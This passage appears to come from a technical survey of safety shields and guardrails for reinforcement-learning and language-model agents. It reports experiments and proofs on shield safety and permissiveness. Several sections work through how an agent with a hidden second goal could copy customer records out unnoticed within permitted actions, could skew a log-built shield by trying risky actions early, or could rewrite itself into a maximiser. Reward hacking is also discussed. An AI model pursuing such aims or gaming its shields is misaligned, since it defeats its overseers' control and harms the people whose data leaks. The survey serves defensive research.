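An agent trained without the filter may instead keep proposing actions that the filter blocks, and jerk back and forth between its own choice and the correction. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a safety filter for complex simulated systems, found that returns fell when the agent trained without the filter. Its results also suggest that a designer can build the filter once and reuse it. New agents trained with a fixed copy of the filter performed about as well as the original agent and stayed safe in 99.98% of cases in one environment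 and 100% in the other.

Oh and colleagues tested their claim with a simulated car that either had to reach a goal between pillars or follow a circle inside a square wall. A perfect filter was out of reach, because exact methods stop working above about six continuous dimensions and the car's sensors supplied 40 or more. They trained a neural network to estimate which states were safe and used it in two filters:

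| | Checks the network's estimate | Simulates the fallback before each action |
|---|---|---|
| How it decides | Blocks an action if the estimate is too low | Blocks an action unless braking afterwards brings the car to a halt safely |
| Violations in training | Some, but fewer than without a filter | None in five runs of each task |
| Final return | Same as without a filter | Same on the goal task, higher on the circle |

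A constraint can't make better policies available, so the filter presumably raised the return on the circle by removing crashes from the training data, which made good policies easier to find.

Neither filter meets the theorem's conditions. The filter that relies on the network's estimate can let a dangerous action through when the estimate is wrong. The filter that simulates a stop is proven safe, because a halted car stays safe. But it blocks any action from which its learned fallback can't recover, even if a better fallback could. The results show that imperfect filters can still work well on two simple tasks.

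### Guardrails that recover

Most guardrails for language models classify text as safe or unsafe and block unsafe text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that blocking doesn't help when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, because doing nothing also ends in a crash. They propose a safety filter that predicts whether the agent could still avoid harm after an action and, if not, substitutes a better action.

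Their filter uses a margin $\ell(s)$, the distance from state $s$ to failure, such as metres from an obstacle or dollars left in a budget. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from there on if the agent does everything it can to avoid failure:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s_0) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

A value of zero or more means the agent can still avoid failure. In the idealised version, these states form $W$. A language model receives only text, such as the code of a web page, so Pandya and colleagues calculate the value from the model's internal representation of that text. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes and called the result ReGuard.

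In the first test, each system steered a simulated car past obstacles by itself. The other language models received instructions but no training for the task.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came much closer to the filter with perfect information than to the untrained models, but it lacks the safety guarantee of a classical shield. It flagged as dangerous only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover, and it wrongly rejected just 1% of the actions from which the best fallback could have recovered. It therefore errs mainly by allowing dangerous actions.

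When ReGuard monitored other language models that were driving, more of them reached the goal than with a guardrail that predicted only whether the next step would end in a crash. Adding a good fallback policy to that one-step guardrail barely helped, because its warnings came too late for recovery.

The evidence outside driving is thinner. In a simulated shop, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to keep the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts and the model it was made from succeeded with five, a difference that could easily be luck. GPT-4o, without further training, also succeeded with seven.

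In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model, only when it predicted danger. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored any advice that did not sound urgent. Pandya and colleagues supplied ReGuard with the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not how well it chose a manoeuvre. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the driver's decision is an uncontrollable event, because a guardrail that can only advise cannot disable it.

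### Where the guarantees stop

If the designer of the cleaning robot believes its brakes never slip, "far, fast" stays in $W$ and the shield permits speeding up. The robot can then fall down the stairs if the floor is wet, even though the shield works as designed.

Alshiekh and colleagues' construction makes errors in the environment model more dangerous. If the environment does something the model rules out, the agent wins the game used to compute the shield, because the shield guarantees safety only in environments that match the model. The shield then permits every action from that point on, so an AI agent would lose all its restrictions just when the model had proved wrong. A designer could instead make the shield halt the agent or call an operator.

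A model is easier to get when the environment is a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model of a grid world with one command and computes the shield before training begins, so the user doesn't have to write or even read the model. Nobody has a comparable program for a company's computer systems and the people who use them. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method also needs a simulator that reliably indicates whether an outcome was safe, and that many kinds of agent lack one.

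Models also grow quickly. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each give a combined model of about ten million states. Engineers can instead write a small supervisor for each rule, but these supervisors may conflict. Suppose one forbids the disk agent to delete logs before the owner has replied, and another forbids messages to the owner until some space is free. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they can leave the agent stuck. Finding such conflicts in general requires examining the combined system again.

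A shield prevents only the outcomes that the designer has listed. A shopping guardrail that keeps the cart below $50 does not stop an agent from filling it with useless items worth $49. Rules for the tool calls of language-model agents have the same limitation.

This kind of shield also does not ensure that the agent gets any work done. The cleaning robot may wait on the landing forever. Supervisory control has a partial remedy called nonblocking, which requires that the system can still complete the task from every state it reaches. This rules out supervisors that make the task impossible, but an agent can still choose to wait.

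Finally, classical shields can be too strict about remote risks, as Heck and colleagues describe. They forbid the robot to speed up even if its brakes slip only once in a million attempts, and in some systems they permit no action at all. If the company's disk and its backups could both fail within the same hour, then the agent can't rule out losing the data from any state, so $W$ is empty. The designer can leave the double failure out of the model, but then the guarantee holds only as long as that failure doesn't happen. Or the designer can accept a small probability of harm, but then checking one step at a time is no longer enough.

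## Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm

Accepting a small probability of harm means setting the safety threshold $\nu$ above zero. The threshold limits the risk of a whole run, but a shield has to permit or block each action individually.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed what is now called the δ-shield (delta-shield). Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from $s$. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the same probability if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits

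$$C_\delta(s) = \{a : \delta\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)\}$$

At $\delta = 1$ the set contains only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it contains every action. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. The set is never empty, because the safest action is always permitted. A fixed limit on the risk of each action could leave the set empty in states where even the safest action exceeds the limit.

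Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the video game Pac-Man, calculating risks over the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate in training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the win rate rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because looking ten steps ahead did not keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

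The δ-shield does not limit the total risk, because it compares each action with the safest one still available, and any risk the agent has already added becomes part of that baseline. Suppose the company's disk is wearing out. If the disk agent copies the data to a new disk now, the copying fails with probability 1%, and every hour of waiting doubles that probability. At $\delta = 0.5$ the shield permits actions at most twice as risky as the safest one, so the agent may wait an hour and copy at 2%. By then the safest choice has a risk of 2%, so the agent may wait another hour, until the risk is 4%. After six hours the risk is 64%, and the shield permits a seventh hour, after which the company is certain to lose the data.

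Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability. They mention a stricter rule that rates each action as if the worst possible choices followed it and applies a fixed limit to that rating, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action. They also suggest lowering $\delta$ whenever the agent stops making progress. This is sensible for Pac-Man, but it would let an agent with other aims gain more permitted actions by stalling.

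The δ-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action carries no risk, any multiple of that risk is also zero, so the shield blocks every risky action, as a classical shield does. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk, instead of their ratio.

### Whether earlier risks should count

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an agent that chooses between actions A and B four times in a row. A is harmless, and B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole run is also 0.1, so a safe agent can take B once at most. They describe three ways to treat B at the second step:

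1. Permit it, because the agent can still meet the limit by taking A from then on.
2. Permit it only if the agent did not take B at the first step.
3. Forbid it.

Könighofer and colleagues prefer the first rule. Their shield permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of harm afterwards, over a fixed number of steps, is at most the threshold. It therefore permits B at every step, and an agent that always takes B comes to harm with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. They acknowledge this drawback. They object to the second rule because it is hard to compute and restricts the agent because of earlier risks that did no harm. The third rule works in this example, but in others it would forbid every action even though safe policies exist.

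The threshold limits the probability of harm measured from the start of the run, so an agent that intends to take B four times exceeds it, even in runs where B happens to do no damage. The objection to the second rule would be reasonable if only the harm that can still occur mattered. A shield could enforce the threshold by permitting B at only one step, fixed in advance. To let the agent choose when to take B, the shield needs history-dependent permission, where the permitted set depends on the agent's earlier actions as well as the present state.

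The first rule can still be useful in training. In a simulation of a delivery drone in gusty wind, Könighofer and colleagues limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of 0%.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield's two guarantees, safety and permissiveness, to harm thresholds $\nu$ above zero. A shield is safe if every policy, after the shield's corrections, causes harm with probability at most $\nu$. It is permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the threshold. They prove that a shield cannot always have both properties, even if its corrections can depend on the whole history of the run.

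In their example, recast here with the disk agent, the agent lands on server A or server B with probability one half each. On either server it can archive some records, which is harmless, or delete the only copy, which counts as the bad outcome. The threshold is 0.5.

| On server A | On server B | Probability of harm | Within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Archive | 0 | Yes |
| Delete | Archive | 0.5 | Yes |
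| Archive | Delete | 0.5 | Yes |
| Delete | Delete | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield is both safe and permissive, and the agent arrives at server A and proposes to delete. The shield must allow the deletion, because blocking it would interfere with the policy in the second row, which is within the threshold, and the shield would then not be permissive. By the same reasoning with the third row, it must allow the deletion on server B. But then the policy in the fourth row passes unchanged and harm is certain, so the shield is not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

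The proof works because an agent following the second row and one following the fourth behave identically on server A. They differ only in what they would do on server B, which the agent never visits in a run that goes to server A. Memory would have solved the earlier two-state example, where the agent passes through both states and the shield could check the first choice before permitting the second. It does not help when the two choices lie on different branches, because the shield has access only to the current run. Someone who could read the agent's whole policy in advance could tell the two agents apart.

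The threshold of 0.5 is unrealistic, but the theorem holds for any value strictly between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 1%, suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of being sent to each server and a 0.5% chance of causing unavoidable harm, and the run otherwise ends harmlessly. The total risk is 1% if the agent deletes on one server and 1.5% if it deletes on both.

### Keeping an account of risk

A shield that cannot fully satisfy both properties can still satisfy one fully and a weaker form of the other. Heck and colleagues design a shield for each case, and both shields keep a running total along the agent's path.

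The first total is the incurred risk, which measures how much more dangerous the agent's choices have been than the safest ones. The agent's choice $d$ in a state may be random, for example half one action and half another, and the shield receives these probabilities. After the choices $d_1, \dots, d_{t+1}$ in states $s_0, \dots, s_t$, the incurred risk is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

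Here $h_k$ is the path up to step $k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability that the agent's choices and chance together produce that path. The bracketed term is the risk that one choice adds. It is weighted by $\Pr(h_k)$, so a reckless choice on an improbable path adds little.

The *optimistic shield* allows a choice as long as the incurred risk stays within $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, the threshold minus the unavoidable risk. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions. It calculates the incurred risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take.

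The *pessimistic shield* treats those other paths as if the agent would have done its worst. It adds up incurred safety, which is how much less dangerous the choices have been than the most dangerous ones:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_{k+1})\big)$$

$V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the highest possible probabilities of harm. The shield allows a choice only if this total is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$, so the agent must act safely before it can choose more freely.

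Heck and colleagues give a numerical example that can be pictured as a drone flying a route in three stages. In each of the first two stages, the drone can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The third stage always carries a crash risk of 0.1. Two detours give a total risk of 0.1, one shortcut gives 0.19, and two shortcuts give 0.271. The threshold is 0.2, so one shortcut is acceptable but two are not. A δ-shield at 0.5 permits both shortcuts, because each one, taken alone, raises the total risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which is less than double.

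Suppose the drone tosses a coin between shortcut and detour in the first stage. The two shields then decide differently:

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Incurred risk | Incurred safety |
| Value after the coin toss | $0.145 - 0.1 = 0.045$ | $0.271 - 0.2305 = 0.0405$ |
| Requirement | At most $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ | At least $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$ |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

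The pessimistic shield sends the drone on the detour instead. That brings the incurred safety to 0.081, which is enough to permit the shortcut in the second stage.

The same example shows why the optimistic shield is unsafe. Suppose the drone always takes the second shortcut after the coin toss. The incurred risk rises to 0.0855 if the toss led to the first shortcut and to 0.09 if it led to the detour. Both are below the threshold of 0.1, so the shield allows the second shortcut either way. But the true risk of this policy is 0.2305, because the shield tracks risk separately on each path and leaves out the risk the drone would have taken on the other.

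The error can be much larger. Suppose the disk agent reaches one of 100 servers at random and the threshold is 1%. Deleting the data on any one server adds an incurred risk of exactly 1%, so the optimistic shield allows the deletion on every server, and harm is certain. The pessimistic shield forbids the deletion on all 100 servers, although permitting it on one would meet the threshold.

Both shields have a weaker form of the missing guarantee. The optimistic shield permits only what some safe policy could have done on the same path. The pessimistic shield blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to that point. A δ-shield guarantees neither. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the safest action has a risk of 10% and another has a risk of 15%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the second action, although no later caution can bring the total risk back to 10%.

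If an agent reveals only the action it has drawn, and not the probabilities it drew from, a safe shield has to treat the action as if the agent had been certain to take it. This preserves safety because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and the shield keeps each of those within the threshold. However, the shield also forbids some mixtures that would have stayed within the threshold.

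### Shields that cannot permit anything more

On the two servers, the pessimistic shield forbids both deletions although it could safely permit one. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield permits deletion only on server A and another only on server B. Infinitely many others lie between these two, because a shield can let the agent delete with probability up to $p$ on server A and up to $1-p$ on server B. The total risk is then at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$.

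None of these shields permits everything that another does, so there is no single most permissive shield. Dräger and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each prohibition a penalty and finding the multi-strategy with the lowest total. Saturation needs no penalties, but it doesn't account for which permissions are worth having. A shield that uses the whole threshold on useless deletions is as saturated as one that uses it on the riskiest step of an important job.

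Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every model and threshold. They also prove that every saturated shield permits at least as much as the pessimistic one, and that combining the permissions of all saturated shields gives exactly the optimistic shield. The optimistic shield is unsafe because it combines sets of permissions that are safe only separately.

### Building a shield from logs

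The existence proof does not supply an algorithm, so Heck and colleagues build shields step by step from records of what agents tried to do. Each record is a history, meaning everything that happened up to some point, together with the choice the agent proposed there. The procedure for the *offline shield* is:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next record and add permission for its choice, together with the choices that led up to it.
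3. Calculate the worst-case probability of harm under the enlarged shield.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most $\nu$, and discard it otherwise.

For the third step, let $J$ be the set of records permitted so far and let $s$ be the last state of history $h$. The worst case is

$$V_J(h) = \max\Big\{V_{\min}(s),\ \max_{d:(h,d)\in J}\ \sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_J(h\,d\,a\,s')\Big\}$$

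This calculation works like Milani Fard and Pineau's worst-case value, except that it attaches permissions to histories rather than states. It always ends, because each step refers to a longer history and the log is finite. Any history not in the log is given the value $V_{\min}$, since the shield permits only the safest actions there.

The result depends on the order of the records. The shield permits whichever deletion the log lists first, on server A or server B, and then has no risk left for the other. The procedure doesn't compare how useful the deletions are, so if the one on A comes first, the shield permits it even if it frees 1 gigabyte and the one on B would free 100. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter the early records, so that poor choices do not use up the threshold. Whoever produces the log can also influence the result. If an agent's own attempts fill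 the log, the agent can get its preferred risks permitted by trying them early.

An *online shield* collects the records while the agent works. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then adds the choice after the run if the worst-case probability of harm stays within the limit. The shield must not change during a run. If it did, an agent that arrived at server A and proposed to delete would be allowed to, because adding this permission alone is safe. If chance had sent the agent to server B instead, the shield would have allowed the deletion there for the same reason. The agent would therefore delete on whichever server it reached, even though each version of the shield was safe.

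The guarantee applies to each run separately. An agent that completes 1,000 runs a day at a threshold of 1% may cause harm ten times a day on average even if the shield works as intended.

### What the shields permitted in tests

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated settings:

- a corridor of 5 × 3 cells with a pit and slippery ground;
- a small and a large drone delivery task with obstacles and other drones;
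- a power management task, where a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out.

The experiments in each setting used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. The thresholds were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in the other settings. Because harm was always avoidable, the original δ-shield blocked every risky choice, which made the additive version the more informative comparison.

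The table shows selected results. Each cell contains the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, followed by the probability of harm. The last column is for an offline shield that ignores history and attaches each permission to a state.

| Setting and agent | Threshold | Risk with no shield | Classical | Additive δ | Offline | Offline, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.0%; 0 | 2.0%; 0 | 2.0%; 0 | 2.0%; 0 |
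| Corridor, greedy | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.0%; 0 | 73.5%; 0.125 | 96.8%; 0.125 | 73.5%; 0.125 |
| Power, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 77.1%; 0 | 100%; 0.479 | 79.2%; 0.010 | 79.4%; 0.009 |
| Power, random | 0.2 | 0.131 | 79.8%; 0 | 100%; 0.131 | 84.1%; 0.006 | 100%; 0.131 |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7%; 0 | 100%; 0.240 | 65.6%; 0.200 | 23.9%; 0.054 |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72.2%; 0 | 83.9%; 0.052 | 72.2%; 0 | 81.2%; 0.027 |
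| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0%; 0 | 91.5%; 0.139 | 74.3%; 0.200 | 16.0%; 0 |

The largest gain is in the corridor at a threshold of 0.2. The greedy agent's own risk there is 0.125, so it needed no shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its choices and the offline shield only 3.2%. Allowing every choice of an agent that is already safe keeps the total risk within the threshold, so the offline shield presumably blocked only choices in histories too rare to appear in the million-step log.

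In power management with a risk threshold of 0.01, the additive δ-shield allowed every action the greedy agent chose, and the resulting risk was nearly 48 times the threshold. The offline shield kept the risk at 0.010 but allowed only about two percentage points more than the classical shield.

Safe shields sometimes gained nothing, for two reasons. In the corridor, the cause was the threshold of 0.05. Even the optimistic shield allowed only 2.0% of the greedy agent's choices there, and since it never blocks a choice that a safe policy could have made on the same path, no safe shield could have allowed more. In the small drone task with the random agent, the optimistic shield allowed almost every choice, but the offline shield allowed no more than the classical one. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history, so a permission learned from one logged run rarely applies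 in the next.

Dropping the history lets each permission apply more often, which helped with the random agents in the table. It hurt with the greedy agent in the drone tasks, because a shield without memory must either always permit or always block a risky choice in a given state.

The additive δ-shield was sometimes better than the safe ones. In the large drone task, it allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 74.3% for the offline shield, and its risk of 0.139 was within the threshold. But the designer has to analyse that particular agent to know that the risk is acceptable, and the same shield could exceed the threshold with another agent.

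The two shields that track incurred risk did poorly in practice. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one. The optimistic shield let the random agent in the large drone task reach a risk of about 0.78, even though the threshold was 0.01. A random agent spreads its choices over so many paths that each path has a tiny probability and therefore a tiny incurred risk.

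The online shield did nearly as well as the offline one in most cases. In the corridor at 0.2 it allowed 93.6% of the greedy agent's choices, but in the small drone task it allowed 53.8%, compared with the offline shield's 65.6%. Heck and colleagues measured the risks of the online and optimistic shields in simulated runs of 50 steps but calculated the others from the model, so the risk figures are not fully comparable. In power management the optimistic shield allowed almost all of the greedy agent's choices, yet its measured risk was 0.165, compared with the 0.479 calculated with no shield.

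The share of allowed choices is also an indirect measure of usefulness. The results do not include how many parcels the drones delivered or how many requests the device served, so we cannot tell how much the extra permissions helped. The logs contain only runs of 50 steps, so a shield built from them permits no risk from the 51st step on.

### What the guarantee costs

A shield that uses histories needs extra memory to store them. The table shows this memory and the number of decisions per second with the greedy agent at a threshold of 0.2. The speeds include simulator time.

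| Setting | States | Classical | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 4.5 MB; 2,700 | 40.1 MB; 2,100 | 72.3 MB; 1,800 |
| Power management | 797 | 1.2 MB; 2,900 | 391.1 MB; 2,300 | 362.1 MB; 1,600 |
| Small drone task | 1,859 | 1.7 MB; 2,700 | 228.6 MB; 1,600 | 431.6 MB; 700 |
| Large drone task | about 87,000 | 10.5 MB; 2,200 | 126.4 MB; 1,800 | 98.8 MB; 900 |

Memory use depends more on how varied the histories are than on the number of states. Without history, the power management shield shrinks from 391.1 to 26.5 MB. Longer runs slow the online shield. In the small drone task, it makes 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step runs and 300 with 200-step runs. Even then, a decision takes less than 4 milliseconds. In most settings, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of logged behaviour.

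These drawbacks are modest. A more demanding requirement is a model that gives the exact probability of every transition, which every calculation uses. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* tries to do without such a model by using recorded transitions to estimate the states from which an agent can remain in a safe region for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the actions that keep it there. It deliberately underestimates the set of these states so that, with a chosen level of confidence, every state in the estimated set qualifies.

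The designer must still know which features of a state and action determine the transition probabilities, and the proof requires a separate, independent data set for each of the $N$ steps. The proof also covers only a region fixed in advance. If the designer uses the same data to search for the region and then keeps updating the shield while the agent runs, the guarantee needs a further proof. Heck and colleagues can safely update their online shield after every run because they already know the probabilities and are learning only which risks the agent tries to take.

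## What an agent can do with a second goal inside its permitted set

A shield with a threshold of 1% limits the probability of the harm its designer specified. The agent may still choose among the permitted actions to serve another purpose, such as passing data to an outsider.

### Computing leakage

Let $g(s,a)$ be the reward the agent collects under this second goal. To compute the leakage of a set-valued policy $C$ for $g$, the most that a compliant policy can achieve, delete every forbidden action from the decision problem, put $g$ in place of the task reward, and solve

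$$V_g(s) = \max_{a \in C(s)} \Big( g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_g(s') \Big), \qquad L_g(C) = V_g(s_0)$$

"Leakage" is not a standard term in research on set-valued policies. Any program that can find an optimal policy for the task can also calculate the leakage in about the same time.

Two quantities from the earlier cases are leakages for particular goals. If $g$ is the negative of the task reward, $L_g(C)$ is the negative of the worst-case value. If $g$ gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches a bad state, without discounting, $L_g(C)$ is the highest probability of harm, which a safe shield keeps at or below $\nu$.

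The calculation works only for goals that somebody has thought of and that the model can represent. If the model treats "process the record" and "process the record and send a copy away" as the same action, the computed leakage for copying is zero, even if the real agent sends copies. The calculation also assumes that the agent pursues $g$ perfectly, so it overestimates what an agent that pursues it imperfectly would achieve.

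### One hundred records

Suppose an agent processes 100 customer records, one per step, with no discounting. At each step it can either process the record or process it and send a copy to an outside address. Processing a record without sending a copy earns a task reward of 1. The second goal is scored by the number of copies sent.

| Cost of copying to the task, per step | Constraint | Records that can leave | Task value lost |
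|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only actions tied for best | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Only actions tied for best | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Slack of 0.01 at each step | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | Total budget of 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | The same budget split evenly, 0.0005 per step | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent sends out every record and still gets a perfect score on its task, so someone monitoring only the score wouldn't notice. A worst-case guarantee like Milani Fard and Pineau's doesn't help much either. With a 1% margin and a penalty of 0.01 for copying, it permits all 100 copies, because every step still yields 99% of the best value.

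The designer can enforce the total budget by fixing the five steps in advance or by adding a count of the copies to the state. With the count, the agent picks which five records to copy and will presumably take the most valuable ones, so the budget protects little if five customers account for most of the company's business.

If each copy reduces performance on the task by $c$ and the total allowed loss is $B$, the agent can send $B/c$ copies, rounded down. As $c$ approaches zero, only the length of the job limits the number, and sending a copy takes very little computing. So slack limits how much the agent can take from the main goal, but it limits the second goal only where the two conflict.

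### How small losses add up

Now suppose the permitted set in each state contains every action within $\eta$ of the best, so that $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \eta$. For a compliant policy $\pi$, the loss in state $s$ has two parts, the loss from the present action and the loss from everything after it:

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \eta + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\big(V^*(s') - V^\pi(s')\big)$$

Let $D$ be the largest loss in any state. No later loss can exceed $D$, so $D \le \eta + \gamma D$, and therefore

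$$D \le \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss is at most 1. This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because an agent that loses $\eta$ at every step forever reaches it.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) prove this bound in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. They also use it to choose the slack in each state, setting $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ to keep the total loss within $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives $\eta = 0.0005$, the same figure as in the last row of the table.

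The even split is stricter than the budget itself, because it forbids a single loss of 0.01 even though the budget allows five of them. Wray and colleagues mention that a designer can relax the split in practice. The split also hinders copying less than the table suggests. If the agent can send a twentieth of a record per step, with a twentieth of the loss, each step is within the slack, and after 100 steps it has sent five whole records.

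### A second goal that the designer sets

A designer who leaves several actions open can also say how to choose among them. Wray and colleagues do this with a lexicographic decision process, in which the objectives have a fixed order, as letters do in a dictionary. The most important objective decides first, and the next one chooses among whatever is left. Slack lets the later objectives choose among near-ties as well as exact ties. If $A_i(s)$ is the set of actions still available when objective $i$ gets its turn, then

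$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i\Big\}$$

Their algorithm finds the best values for the first objective, removes actions from the permitted sets, and solves the problem again for the next objective using only the actions that remain. This second calculation is the same as the one for leakage, except that a goal the designer approves of replaces $g$.

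The order of the goals can also vary from state to state. Wray and colleagues planned routes through ten American cities for a car that can drive itself on faster roads. While the driver is attentive, the planner puts saving time first, with ten seconds of slack that it may use to favor roads where the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it puts avoiding fatigue first. On a map of central Boston, the planner chose a more direct route for the attentive driver and a longer, self-driving route for the tired one. Wray and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of the objectives can't always reproduce such a policy, because different states may need contradictory weights.

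For New York, with 3,608 states, the lexicographic method took 16,219 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 12% longer than the 14,522 seconds for a weighted sum. A graphics card cut the lexicographic method's time to 526 seconds. A designer who can solve the original problem should also be able to compute leakage for a handful of second goals.

For the agent with the records, an obvious second objective is to send out as little data as possible. With no slack on that objective, the next cut removes copying and the leakage falls to zero. But the designer has to think of this objective in advance. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein make this less necessary with an agent that learns a penalty for side effects from feedback while it operates. The penalty becomes an objective in a lexicographic process with slack. They report that this reduced side effects in three test domains.

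The designer also has to enforce the second objective in the same way as the first, by removing actions from the permitted sets, since an agent with its own aims will not adopt an objective just because it appears in the specification. Some objectives don't help even when enforced. If the second objective is to finish early and copying takes no extra time, both actions remain permitted.

A theorem about reward functions suggests that no simple second objective will remove the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward unhackable if raising the expected substitute can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy alike. The theorem still applies when the agent is limited to permitted sets, because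 the compliant policies are all the stochastic policies of a smaller decision problem. So for almost any second objective, some compliant policy scores better on the objective than another but is worse for the designer. The theorem doesn't show that the *best* policy for the objective is bad, and a well-chosen objective may still do more good than harm.

### An agent that chooses for itself

Without an enforced second objective, the agent itself chooses among the permitted actions. AI safety researchers have discussed a version of this called "satisficing". A satisficer accepts any action whose expected value reaches a target, so it resembles an agent with a permitted set and no rule for choosing within it. It sounds safer than a maximiser, which looks for the highest value it can get, because it has no reason to go to extremes once it reaches its target.

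Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this is a false comfort. Let $U$ be what the agent values. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected $U$, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U]$$

A satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser, which then works out how to get there. Armstrong notes an exception where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

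A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she will accept the nine because it is enough, so her expectation is $\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 8.5$, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for ten, and her expectation will be exactly 9.

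Several readers disagreed with Armstrong. One pointed out that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself be a satisfactory action, whereas staying as it is might not be. That makes the change permissible for the satisficer, but the inequality doesn't prove that the satisficer wants it. What a satisficer does with two acceptable options depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify.

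Another reply is to put the target inside the utility function, so that the agent maximises the expected value of $\min(\text{paperclips}, 9)$. Ten paperclips are then worth no more than nine, and Sally gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong accepts this but considers such an agent already a maximiser, with a bounded utility. It might obsessively recount its nine paperclips to become slightly more certain that they exist.

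Sally could also commit to her whole strategy before the coin toss, including refusing the nine. She would not have to rewrite herself, though in this game she would act just as a maximiser does. If several strategies reach the target, she would still use her tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces an approach that, in its simplest form, has the agent make the expected value of some quantity *equal* to a target. Maximising the quantity would normally overshoot the target, though the game show is an exception because the most Sally can expect there is exactly nine. Many policies usually hit the target, so the agent can use a second goal to choose between them.

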